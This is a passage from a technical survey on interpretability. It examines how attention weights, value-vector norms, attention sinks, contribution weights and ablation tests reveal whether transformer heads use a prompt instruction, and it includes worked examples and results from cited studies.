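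Some of the improvement may have come from handling one attention sink, the end-of-sentence token, which received heavy attention but had a short vector. Kobayashi and colleagues let both methods choose this token and counted it as "no alignment", but they suspect that earlier studies removed it. An analyst who simply dropped the token might therefore have achieved part of the gain without measuring any vector lengths.

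The choice of word also mattered more than the choice of measure. With attention weights, switching from the word about to be written to the word just read reduced the best error rate by 17.9 points. Switching from attention weights to norm-weighted attention reduced it by 6.3 points for the word about to be written and 4.8 points for the word just read. An analyst who correctly weights a head's attention to an instruction can still reach the wrong conclusion by looking at the wrong step of the answer.

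A head or layer with a large norm-weighted total may be doing a different job from the one the analyst is looking for. The layer with the largest average had an error rate of 25.0 for the word just read, equal to the best layer, but 83.0 for the word about to be written.

### Vector lengths in current decoder models

Chat models are decoders, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured the lengths of value vectors, before the output matrix is applied, in five decoders: LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3.2-1B, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The first token's value vector was typically between 0.05 and 0.30 times as long as the median vector in the same head, while the other tokens' vectors were all of similar length.

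If all the vectors other than the sink's have exactly the same length, norm-weighted attention takes a simple form. Let s be the sink's share of attention, λ the sink's length relative to the other tokens, and m the attention mass of an instruction that doesn't include the sink. The instruction's norm-weighted share is then

m / (1 − s + λs)

This equals the raw mass m when λ is 1 and the share after dropping the sink when λ is 0. In such a head, weighting by length removes most of the sink's contribution and leaves the relative weights of the other tokens unchanged.

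It can therefore cause one of the same problems as dropping the sink. In the earlier comparison, head A, which was nearly idle, gave 0.95 of its attention to the sink and 0.04 to the instruction, while head B, which was active, gave 0.30 and 0.35. With λ at 0.30, the instruction's norm-weighted shares are 12% in head A and 44% in head B. With λ at 0.05, they are 41% and 49%, and with λ at 0.01, they are 67% and 50%, so head A ranks above head B. As the sink's value vector gets shorter, a nearly idle head looks more like a specialist. Using the products without dividing them by their sum avoids this, because the sink's length then has no effect on the instruction's total.

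A sink's contribution can matter even when its value vector is short. For each position, Mudarisov and colleagues found the token with the largest product of attention weight and value length, again before the output matrix. In about 60% of heads in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 51% in Gemma-7B, this was most often the first token. In the other three models, the largest group of heads was the one where it was most often neither the first token nor the current one. The first token can have the largest product and still contribute less than the other tokens combined. If it gets 0.80 of the attention and its value vector is a tenth of the usual length, its product is 0.08. Twenty other tokens with 0.01 of the attention each and vectors of the usual length have products of only 0.01, but these add up to 0.20.

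*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports a similar pattern in the older GPT-2, where tokens that received little attention could have much longer value vectors than tokens that received a lot. If the heavily attended tokens were mostly sinks, this would fit Mudarisov and colleagues' finding that ordinary tokens have value vectors of similar length.

Chat prompts can have several tokens with short value vectors. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) shows a prompt for LLaMA2-7B-Chat in which the first and eleventh tokens are both sinks with unusually short value vectors. In DeepSeek-14B, two tokens of the chat template behave like ordinary tokens until layer 22. After that, their value vectors become about as short as the first token's. Weighting by length adjusts for such changes layer by layer, which a fixed list of tokens to drop can't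 do.

A sink's value vector doesn't have to be short. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector could dominate a head's output at many positions. Analysts should therefore measure the vector's length in the model they are studying.

### Why the first token's vector is short

The first token's short value vector could be a fixed property of that token, or training could produce it because heads need somewhere to put unused attention. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, tested this by training pairs of models that differed only in whether each head had a learned sink logit, the extra score with no value vector that some recent models use. Wang divided the average length of the first token's value vectors by the average length at the fifth and later tokens. These lengths, too,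 were measured before the output matrix was applied.

| Model and layers | Attention on the sink logit | First token's share of the rest | First token's length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, standard | – | 6.0% | 0.42 |
| 124 million parameters, sink logit | 31.1% | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| 350 million parameters, standard | – | 11.1% | 0.36 |
| 350 million parameters, sink logit | 53.0% | 0.7% | 1.01 |
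| gpt-oss-20b, sliding-window layers | 48% | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| gpt-oss-20b, full-attention layers | 34% | 6.4% | 1.31 |

When the models had a separate place for unused attention, the first token's value vector returned to ordinary length in both model sizes. This is good evidence that training shortens the vector because the token serves as a sink. Wang measured only one training run of each model, but the change is large and the same at both sizes.

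OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has a sink logit in every head, mostly fits this account. Its sliding-window layers are weak evidence about where attention goes because each token can attend only to recent tokens, so most positions in Wang's 1,024-token texts can't reach the first one. The full-attention layers are more informative. In six of the twelve, the first token still gets 9% to 17% of the visible attention, but its value vector is 1.1 to 2.9 times the usual length. An analyst who drops the first token by habit would remove information these heads use.

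Norm-weighted attention therefore corrects less in a model with a sink logit. Dividing the products of attention weight and value norm by their total hides how idle a head is, as does rescaling the visible weights. The undivided products still show how idle it is.

Wang also trained a model in which a learned gate could scale down each value vector according to its content. The first token received 7.1% of the attention, and its value vector was longer than average before the gate, with a length ratio of 1.16, but the gate let little of it through. In a model with such gates, an analyst therefore has to measure lengths after the gate as well as after the output matrix.

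### Do common instruction words have short vectors?

In BERT, common words tend to have shorter vectors, which could be a problem when judging whether a head uses an instruction. Words such as "not", "no" and "only" are common, and they can reverse or restrict an instruction. If their vectors were short because the words are common, norm-weighted attention to "not" in "Do not mention the price" would be low, even in a head that used the word.

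It is an open question whether this happens in chat models. The BERT result is a correlation across all words, and Kobayashi and colleagues don't report a length for "not". The closest measurement is indirect and suggests that it doesn't happen. Wang trained a 124-million-parameter model with a gate that scaled down each value vector based only on its length, reducing shorter vectors more. The gate reduced the vectors for newlines, punctuation and words such as "the" and "and" the most, to between 0.36 and 0.43 of their length on average. "Not" was among the words it reduced least, with "which", "can" and "will", to between 0.50 and 0.56.

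So in that model, the vectors for "not" were probably longer than those for "the", although both words are common. But the gate's threshold differed between heads, and the model had learned to work with the gate, so its vectors may differ from a standard model's. Wang also measured the vectors' length before the output matrix was applied, and did so on ordinary web text.

A direct test would compare the projected value vectors of "not" with those of neighbouring words, head by head, across many instructions. It would also have to include the words after "not", because by the middle layers the vector at "mention" may already encode the prohibition, and a head could get it from there.

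### Adding the residual stream and normalisation

Norm-weighted attention compares what tokens add through a head, but says nothing about how much the head's output matters beside what is already in the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the measure to cover this. In BERT, each layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the token's existing vector x_i and then normalises the result:

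y = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij(h) f_h(x_j) + x_i

LN(y) = ((y − mean(y)) / s(y)) ⊙ γ + β

Here s(y) is the standard deviation of the numbers in y, and γ and β are learned vectors. Because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, each part of y can have its own share of the normalised result:

g(y_j) = ((y_j − mean(y_j)) / s(y)) ⊙ γ

The split is exact as long as s(y) keeps the value it had in the actual run. Removing a token would also change s(y), so the formula doesn't predict the effect of removal.

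The researchers then divided the result into what came from other tokens, C, and what came from the token itself through attention or the residual stream, P. The constant β belongs to neither. Their context-mixing ratio is

‖C‖ / (‖C‖ + ‖P‖)

The table shows the average ratios for two models on the Wikipedia text, as the calculation takes in more of the layer.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
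|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| The same, plus the residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Most of the drop comes from including the residual stream. Judged by attention weights alone, a token's new vector comes almost entirely from other tokens, but more than four fifths of it comes from the token itself. Abnar and Zuidema assumed in 2020 that the residual stream and the attention output counted equally, which puts the share from other tokens at 48.6% for BERT-base, far above the measured value. The share was higher in some small models, with 37% in BERT-tiny compared with 15% in BERT-large.

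A norm-weighted share of 18% for an instruction is therefore 18% of a total that may be small. The instruction may still have a considerable effect on the answer, because small contributions can accumulate as each layer adds to the residual stream, and a small vector in the right direction may be enough to decide between two next words.

The BERT percentages probably don't carry over to chat models. BERT mostly had to reproduce words already in its input, which favours keeping a token's own vector. At the hidden words it had to predict, the ratio rose to 19% to 30% in the middle and later layers, compared with 15% to 20% overall. A chat model predicts a new word at every position, so it may draw more on context throughout.

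Most chat models also normalise before attention and add the heads' output directly to the residual stream. In these models, the first three rows of the calculation have straightforward counterparts, but the fourth doesn't. Kobayashi and colleagues left this design to future work, along with the feed-forward networks, which their 2021 measure doesn't cover.

### Length ignores direction

Norm-weighted attention can't test the third premise, that the contributions don't cancel, because it ignores their directions. The total is only an upper limit on the length of the head's output:

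‖o_i‖ ≤ Σ_j α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this inequality, with lengths measured before the output matrix is applied, to explain why a head that attends mostly to short vectors does almost nothing. This works because a small upper limit forces a small output. The output can still be small when the limit is large, so a high norm-weighted total for an instruction is less conclusive than a low one.

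The sum of the weighted lengths can be much larger than the length of the output vector, even when no value vectors point in opposite directions. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the value vectors of ordinary tokens were nearly at right angles to one another in the LLaMA and Mistral models, with a median cosine of about 0.1, and somewhat more aligned in the Gemma models, at about 0.4. Suppose a 20-token instruction has a norm-weighted total of 0.10, spread evenly over its tokens. If every pair of its vectors had a cosine of 0.1, the instruction would add a vector of length 0.04. At a cosine of 0.4, the length would be 0.07. A single token with the same total would add a vector of length 0.10. Summing lengths therefore overstates the contribution of a long instruction relative to that of a sink or a single important word.

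Part of this is easy to fix. Instead of adding the lengths, an analyst can add the instruction's weighted vectors and take the length of the sum:

‖Σ_j∈S α_ij f(x_j)‖

Kobayashi and colleagues did the same across heads in their translation test. This accounts for the directions of the vectors within the instruction, but not for whether the rest of the prompt reinforces or opposes the instruction.

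The effect of deleting a token also depends on direction. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) considers what happens when someone removes a token and the remaining weights grow to sum to 1 again. From its formula, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the head's output changes by

(α_ij / (1 − α_ij)) · (o_i − f(x_j))

The effect of deleting a token depends on the distance between its value vector and the head's output. Deleting a token with a long value vector changes nothing if that vector already equals the output.

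In the worked example, suppose the three value vectors are at right angles. Setting each to zero in turn changes the output by 0.07 for the sink, 0.10 for the instruction and 0.40 for the question, which are the norm-weighted values. Deleting each token and rescaling the remaining weights changes the output by 0.96, 0.11 and 0.40. The sink goes from last to first because deleting it makes the other weights more than three times as large. Its own vector adds little to the output, but its share of the attention reduces the contribution of every other token, including the instruction.

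## Direction, cancellation and whether sinks are empty

Testing the third premise, that the contributions don't cancel, requires a measure that depends on direction as well as length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose the contribution weight, which compares each token's contribution with the head's output.

### The contribution weight

Write o_i for the head's output at the current token and ṽ_j for the projected value vector of token j. The contribution weight of token j is

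c_ij = ⟨o_i, α_ij ṽ_j⟩ / ‖o_i‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in broadly opposite directions and zero when they are at right angles. The weighted vectors add up to o_i, so the contribution weights add up to 1, but individual weights can be negative or greater than 1.

The measure is the product of three factors, namely the attention weight, the vector's length relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two:

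c_ij = α_ij · (‖ṽ_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) · cos(o_i, ṽ_j)

In the earlier three-token example, the sink, the instruction and the question added vectors of length 0.07, 0.10 and 0.40. Suppose these vectors are (0, 0.07), (−0.10, 0) and (0.40, 0), so that the instruction's vector points opposite to the question's and the sink's is at right angles to both. The head then outputs (0.30, 0.07), which has length 0.31.

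| | Sink | Instruction | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Relative length | 0.32 | 3.25 | 6.49 |
| Cosine with the output | 0.23 | −0.97 | 0.97 |
| Contribution weight | 0.05 | −0.32 | 1.26 |

The instruction's share of norm-weighted attention was 18%. Its contribution weight was −0.32, so without the instruction, the output would extend 32% further in its present direction.

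When an instruction has many tokens, an analyst can add up their contribution weights, because each weight measures only the part of a token's vector that points along the output.

Within one head, the contribution weights sum to 1 even if the head outputs almost nothing, so a head with little effect can still appear to focus on the instruction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's second version avoids this by comparing each vector with the combined output of all the heads in the layer, so that the contributions sum to 1 over all heads and tokens together. They are still only shares of what attention adds, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT-type models, what attention adds is much less than what the token keeps of its own vector.

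### What the sign and size leave open

A model can be using an instruction even when the instruction's contribution is negative. Suppose the instruction is "Do not mention the price" and the user asks about a hotel room. The question's tokens might push the head's output toward prices, and the instruction's tokens might subtract some of that push. The contribution would then be negative because the ban is working. If the word "price" in the instruction instead reinforced the push, the contribution would be positive and the ban would be backfiring.

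An instruction can also have a contribution weight of 0 and still have a large effect on the output. If the instruction's vector in the example were four times as long, it would add (−0.40, 0) and cancel the question exactly. The output would be (0, 0.07), so the sink would get a contribution weight of 1, and the question and the instruction would both get 0. Yet removing the instruction would increase the length of the output from 0.07 to 0.41.

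Short vectors at right angles to the rest of the output also score low. If a token's vector is at right angles to the sum of everything else the head adds, and r times as long, its contribution weight is r² / (1 + r²), which is about 4% at r = 0.2. A head might copy the topic of a question with a long vector and add "in French" with a short one at right angles. Later layers could read the short vector's direction separately and use it to set the language of every word.

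The contribution weight therefore describes how the head produced its output. Whether the instruction affects the answer depends on what later layers do with that output.

### Removing tokens by rank

To test their measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B by four scores:

- the attention weight
- norm-weighted attention
- norm-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output
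- the contribution weight without its sign, calculated across all heads in the layer.

For each head, they averaged a token's score over all later positions. They then set the projected value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less well. The texts were maths problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens.

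A good score should rank the tokens a model needs above those it doesn't. Contribution weights did this best in all four models, at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, and adding direction improved the results more than adding length did. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the researchers also removed low-ranked tokens during tasks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The model kept its original accuracy at higher removal rates when they chose the tokens by contribution weight.

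Direction may help so much in this test because the researchers removed many tokens at once. Setting one value vector to zero moves the head's output by exactly the token's norm-weighted attention, whatever the vector's direction. When many vectors are removed together, those that point along the output add up, while those in scattered directions partly cancel.

In a second version, they ranked tokens across all layers together instead of within each layer. Contribution weights still did better in most cases, but by a smaller margin, and the results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B became erratic.

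These results support using direction to rank tokens, but they don't show that the sign is informative, because the score ignored it. A token that strongly opposed the output ranked as high as one that strongly reinforced it. The test also measured how well models predict text in general rather than whether they follow instructions. Averaging over all later positions would give a low rank to an instruction that a head reads only once, such as a request to end with a question.

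### What happens when the test includes sinks

In the main test, Cunningham and Muça Cirone left the sinks in place. They kept every token whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the start marker's, because removing such tokens did disproportionate damage under the attention-based scores.

In an appendix, they lifted this protection. Ranking by attention put the sinks at the top, and removing them made the models collapse immediately. Removing the tokens with the largest contribution weights damaged the models more gradually. The researchers conclude that ranking tokens by attention wrongly identifies sinks as the most critical.

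Their own scoring rule supports the opposite conclusion. In the main test, a score did better if removing its top-ranked tokens did more damage, and attention did best here. The bottom of the ranking raises the same problem. Most of the scores rated Qwen3-8B's several sinks as unimportant, but the model got worse early on when the researchers removed them. So a model can need a token that contributes little to the output by these measures.

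Some of the damage may be indirect. Setting the first token's value vector to zero in every layer also removes what that token adds to itself. In the earliest layers, this could disturb the massive activation that makes the token a sink and change where every later head attends.

### Which factors vary between tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also asked how much of the variation in contribution weights comes from each factor. They took one factor, or the product of two, and fitted the contribution weights as a multiple of it. The table gives R², the proportion of the variance each fit explains, for LLaMA-3.1-8B on educational web text.

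| Factors included | All tokens | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative length | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.036 | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention and relative length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention and cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length and cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

These figures describe the contribution weight, not the model's behaviour. The weight is by definition the product of the three factors, so together they would explain 100% of it. A low figure for attention alone doesn't prove that attention is a poor guide to what the model uses.

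In the table, attention explains 45% of the variance in contribution weights for later tokens, where the words of an instruction usually sit. Adding length raises this to 58%, and adding direction instead raises it to 83%. The smaller gain from length fits the finding by Mudarisov and colleagues that ordinary tokens have value vectors of similar length. For the first token, attention explains only 8%, so a change in the sink's share of attention is weak evidence about what it contributes. The results on maths problems were almost the same.

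Accounting for direction also narrows the set of tokens that matter. Without the first token, LLaMA-3.1-8B's attention had an average entropy of 2.61, equivalent to an even split over about 14 tokens. Weighting attention by vector length barely changed the entropy, to 2.58. The entropy of the contribution weights, again ignoring their signs, was 2.27, equivalent to an even split over about 10 tokens. Some tokens that receive attention therefore add vectors that hardly point along the output.

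### An older measure based on distance

Another way to account for direction is to measure how close each token's vector comes to the output. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, start from Kobayashi and colleagues' split of a layer's output y_i into one vector per token, T_i(x_j). These vectors include the attention weights, the residual stream and normalisation. The distance and the score are

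d_ij = ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ij) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ik)

The subscript 1 means that the distance adds up absolute differences instead of squaring them. The scores sum to 1, and a token scores zero if its vector is at least as far from the output as the zero vector is.

For the three-token head, without the residual stream or normalisation, this measure gives the question 74%, the sink 26% and the instruction 0%. A token that the head ignored completely would also get 0%, so the measure can't distinguish an instruction that opposes the question from one that has no effect. The contribution weight does distinguish them, giving −0.32 for the first and 0 for the second.

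Ferrando and colleagues tested the measure on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, using three sets of reviews labelled by sentiment and a test of subject-verb agreement. They traced the scores back to the input words by multiplying them through the layers, then deleted the highest-ranked words and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell. To isolate the effect of direction, they compared vector lengths with a version of their measure that uses ordinary squared distances.

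| Average fall in probability, BERT | Lengths | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.134 | 0.300 |
| Long film reviews | 0.148 | 0.286 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.082 | 0.212 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.273 | 0.374 |

The distance measure also did better in every comparison on the other two models, and when the researchers kept only the highest-ranked words instead of deleting them. Together with the newer removal tests, these results are good evidence that direction matters in models of quite different designs.

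Cunningham and Muça Cirone correctly object that distances can't separate reinforcement from opposition. But the formula they criticise, ‖o_i − v_j W_O‖₁, leaves out the attention weight. In the three-token head, this formula would make the sink the closest token to the output and the question the furthest. With the attention weights included, as in Ferrando and colleagues' version, the question is the closest. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also left the distance measure out of their removal tests, so those tests don't show which of the two methods ranks tokens better.

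Ferrando and colleagues avoid squares because a few dimensions of a transformer's vectors often hold disproportionately large values, and squaring makes these dominate. Contribution weights may have the same problem, because a dot product multiplies large values in the output by large values in a token's vector, which has much the same effect. In their tests, absolute differences usually worked better than squares. With RoBERTa on long film reviews, for example, the probability fell by 0.266 with absolute differences and by 0.203 with squares.

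### Sinks as idle resting places

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) supports the usual view that a sink lets a head add almost nothing. It studied models with one to three layers trained on a toy task, and found that some heads had a sink on inputs from certain domains and worked without one on others. It also reports that many heads in Llama and OLMo behave similarly, and that sinks, short value vectors and massive activations reinforce one another during training.

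If this account is complete, the sink's contribution is close to zero and an analyst can ignore its value vector. The sink's share of attention would still show whether the head is active on the current input. A head that is dormant in casual conversation might start attending to the system prompt when the user asks for code, so testing it on only one kind of text could be misleading.

### Sinks that oppose other tokens

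Sinks' value vectors also have a typical direction. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's projected value vector had a cosine of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, while the later tokens' vectors had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues measured value vectors before the output matrix was applied and found median cosines of −0.1 to −0.2 in all five models they tested.

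Cunningham and Muça Cirone then shortened the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30, where LLaMA-3.1-8B has sinks, without changing the attention weights. On 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens, perplexity rose steadily as the vector approached zero, which suggests that the vector is not merely a harmless remainder.

They propose that the sink suppresses information. A head that mostly attends to the sink still gives many other tokens a little weight, and because these tokens' vectors share a direction, their small contributions add up. The sink's opposing vector cancels this drift. Their model of the output's length is

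‖o‖² ≈ α²‖ṽ₁‖² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²

where α is the sink's share of attention, ṽ₁ its projected value vector, κ the length of the weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, and γ the dot product of that average with ṽ₁. Because γ is negative, the output is shortest when the sink gets somewhat less than all of the attention.

For example, suppose the other tokens' vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another, while the sink's vector has length 0.1 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them. With many such tokens, κ is about 0.45 and γ is −0.02. The output is shortest, with a length of 0.08, when the sink gets 88% of the attention. Its length is 0.10 when the sink gets all the attention.

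An empty sink would shorten the output even more. If the sink's value vector were zero and it still received 88% of the attention, the output's length would be 0.05. The opposing vector changes the output's direction. It reduces the output along the direction the other tokens share from 0.054 to 0.014, but adds a component of length 0.08 at right angles to that direction. If this is suppression, it removes a particular kind of content without making the head's total output small.

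The perplexity result doesn't show which part of the sink's vector the model depends on. Earlier work by Shi and colleagues suggests that the first token's state barely varies with the text, so its value vector may act as a constant that later layers depend on. Removing it would then worsen perplexity even if the vector didn't oppose anything. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by deleting only the opposing part of the vector, or only the part at right angles to it.

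As further evidence, Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that the outputs of nearly idle heads lay outside the cone that contains 90% of the other tokens' value vectors, but moved inside when the sink's value vector was set to zero. The move is unsurprising, though, because without the sink a head's output is a weighted average of the other vectors.

Their figures for the first token's average contribution complicate the picture further.

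| Average for the first token | LLaMA-1B | LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.632 | 0.708 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.147 | 0.159 |
| Contribution weight | 0.243 | 0.142 |

The first token's contributions are positive, so on average it pushes in the same direction as the layer's output, even though it opposes the other tokens' vectors. This fits many heads jointly adding a constant at least as well as it fits suppression. In the smaller model, accounting for direction increases the first token's share, although the researchers state that it reduces the share further in all their models. They also tested a 3B model, but its three figures are identical to the 8B model's, probably because of a copying error.

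Sinks clearly aren't empty in these models, but the case that they exist to suppress information is weaker. Gu and colleagues' small models predicted text just as well when each head had an extra key with a value vector of zero. A model can apparently learn to work without an opposing sink, even if LLaMA-3.1-8B relies on one.

### Sinks that carry tags

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* that sinks later in the prompt label the tokens that attend to them, in a process they call "catch, tag, and release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, the head adds the sink's value vector to each of them as a shared tag, and later layers use the tag to distinguish the group from other tokens.

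Their example is a small two-layer model that has to average the numbers after a separator and ignore those before it. Each number x starts as the vector (x, −1), and the separator as (0, −s), where s is large.

1. In the first layer, the numbers after the separator attend almost entirely to it. Those before it can't, because it comes after them.
2. The value matrix turns the separator's vector into (0, s), so each number after it becomes roughly (x, s).
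3. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all numbers with a large second coordinate and averages their first coordinates.

As s grows, the output approaches the correct average. The separator's value vector carries the information the second layer needs, even though the separator looks like a typical sink because it gets nearly all the attention in the first layer and has no number of its own to pass on. The proof shows only that one particular setting of the weights solves the task this way, although the paper says the task requires this mechanism.

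Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 of a real model, Phi-3 Medium, that had two sinks in one prompt. The head's outputs formed groups according to which sink each token attended to, and a similar grouping appeared in the residual stream at layer 17. This shows that the tag could survive for many layers, but not that later layers use it.

They also compared methods of removing half of the model's weights. One method, OATS, preserves a simple component of the weight matrices that seems to produce the sinks. Wanda and SparseGPT don't preserve it, and the models they compressed lost some of the sinks. On MMLU, the compressed models scored about the same without worked examples in the prompt. With up to five examples, the OATS version scored higher than the others, while the SparseGPT version didn't improve. Tags that separate one example from the next would explain this, but the methods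 differ in other ways that could also affect learning from examples.

Zhang and colleagues accept the earlier explanations for the first token and apply their own account to later sinks that depend on the text. These later sinks are the most likely to matter for instructions. A marker or newline at the end of a system message could tag everything after it as conversation, and a head that attended to the marker would help the model separate the instruction from the user's text. Excluding all delimiters from the analysis would hide this, while counting the marker as part of the instruction would wrongly suggest that the head had read the instruction's content.

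### Sinks with long value vectors

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* treats sinks as a mixed group in which only those with long value vectors strongly affect the output. The study trains a simple classifier to detect false answers from the scores of the tokens with the highest average attention in each head. The classifier worked better than six other attention-based methods in 23 of 28 combinations of models and datasets.

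The evidence about vector lengths is less direct. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the layers that mattered most to the classifier were often those where attention outputs had different lengths for true and false answers. The researchers infer that the informative sinks have long value vectors, but they note that the pattern doesn't hold in some layers and doesn't establish a cause.

Their definition of a sink also includes tokens that others would exclude, because they take a fixed number of top-scoring tokens per head, whether or not the tokens' meaning justifies the attention. The highest-scoring token was nearly always in the prompt and was usually the start marker, but from third place down, more and more of the tokens came from the model's own answer. Some of these may be ordinary words whose meaning justified the attention.

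Wang measured gpt-oss-20b directly and found that the first token had a long value vector in several layers that attended to it heavily. This is stronger evidence that such sinks exist.

### Dropping sinks from an analysis

Much of this evidence is compatible. The first token may both mark a head as idle and supply a vector the model relies on, while a later separator supplies a tag. Whether an analyst can ignore a sink depends on what the analysis is meant to show.

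It makes sense to exclude the sink when finding out which words a head selects. Mudarisov and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how clearly the weighted value vectors of a head's most-attended tokens separate from the rest. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the score for the top 16 tokens was about 0.6 without the sink and 0.15 with it. Across their five models, including the sink typically halved the score. A list of a head's most-attended tokens that includes the sink therefore mixes two kinds of token. Even without the sink, many tokens outside the list had vectors similar to those inside it, so the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

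An explanation of a head's output has to include the sink. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.3, and 0.05 to an instruction whose value vector has length 1. If the cosine between the two vectors is −0.2, the instruction adds 0.05 in its own direction and the sink subtracts 0.048. Leaving out the sink would make the output seem to move much further in the instruction's direction than it does. Reporting the two contributions separately would show this cancellation, even when the sink is the instruction's first word.

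Comparing two prompts cancels the sink's part of the output, much as it does for attention mass, but only if the sink's share of attention stays the same. If that share drops from 0.80 to 0.70 between "Always reply in French" and "Always reply in German", the total weight on the other tokens grows by half, and part of the difference between the outputs is unrelated to the language.

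## Gradients and ablation against attention

The measures so far describe what a head adds to the residual stream. The fourth premise is that this addition changes the answer, and the fifth is that the instruction's content is still stored at the instruction's own tokens. Both are causal claims, so testing them requires changing something inside the model and checking the output, or calculating how a small change would affect it. Several groups used these methods in 2019 and disagreed about whether attention explains a model's predictions.

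### Attention against gradients in recurrent models

Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs in *Attention is not Explanation*. These recurrent models read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention explains a prediction, words with more attention should also matter more by other measures, and very different attention weights should give a different prediction.

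They checked the ranking of words using gradients and leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and records how much the output changes. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For tasks with two classes, the table gives the average τ for the class coded 0.

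| Task | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, no mixing of words | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Long film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The middle column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before attention. Agreement was much better there, and Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's mixing of information between words explains the difference. The BiLSTM's vector for a word can hold information from every other word, so a weight on the vector isn't a weight on the word, and the fifth premise fails even with only one attention layer.

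Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention, except on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose ranking is mostly noise and could lower τ, but noise alone wouldn't explain this gap in agreement.

They then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had received a large share. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", but weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction. The hospital notes were an exception, because changing the attention usually changed the model's prediction when it had classified a patient as diabetic, probably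 because a few words are enough to determine that classification.

### Removing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether attention weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer itself. In models that classified questions by topic or predicted review ratings, they set the weights of chosen words or sentences to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

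Removing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one. But in most cases it didn't change the predicted class, even in models that usually attended to ten or fewer sentences. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, and any one of them may be enough to identify the topic.

They therefore removed items in order of rank until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by gradient (how sensitive the decision was to each attention weight) often needed fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

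In models that did not mix information between words before attention, attention did as well as gradients or better. Models that mixed only neighbouring words changed their decisions after fewer removals than fully recurrent ones. Two separate studies thus suggest that this mixing is a main source of the trouble.

### The reply and what it settled

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the gradient comparison convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. For a long film review of about 179 words, they could adjust 179 weights to match a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can explain a prediction without being the only possible explanation.

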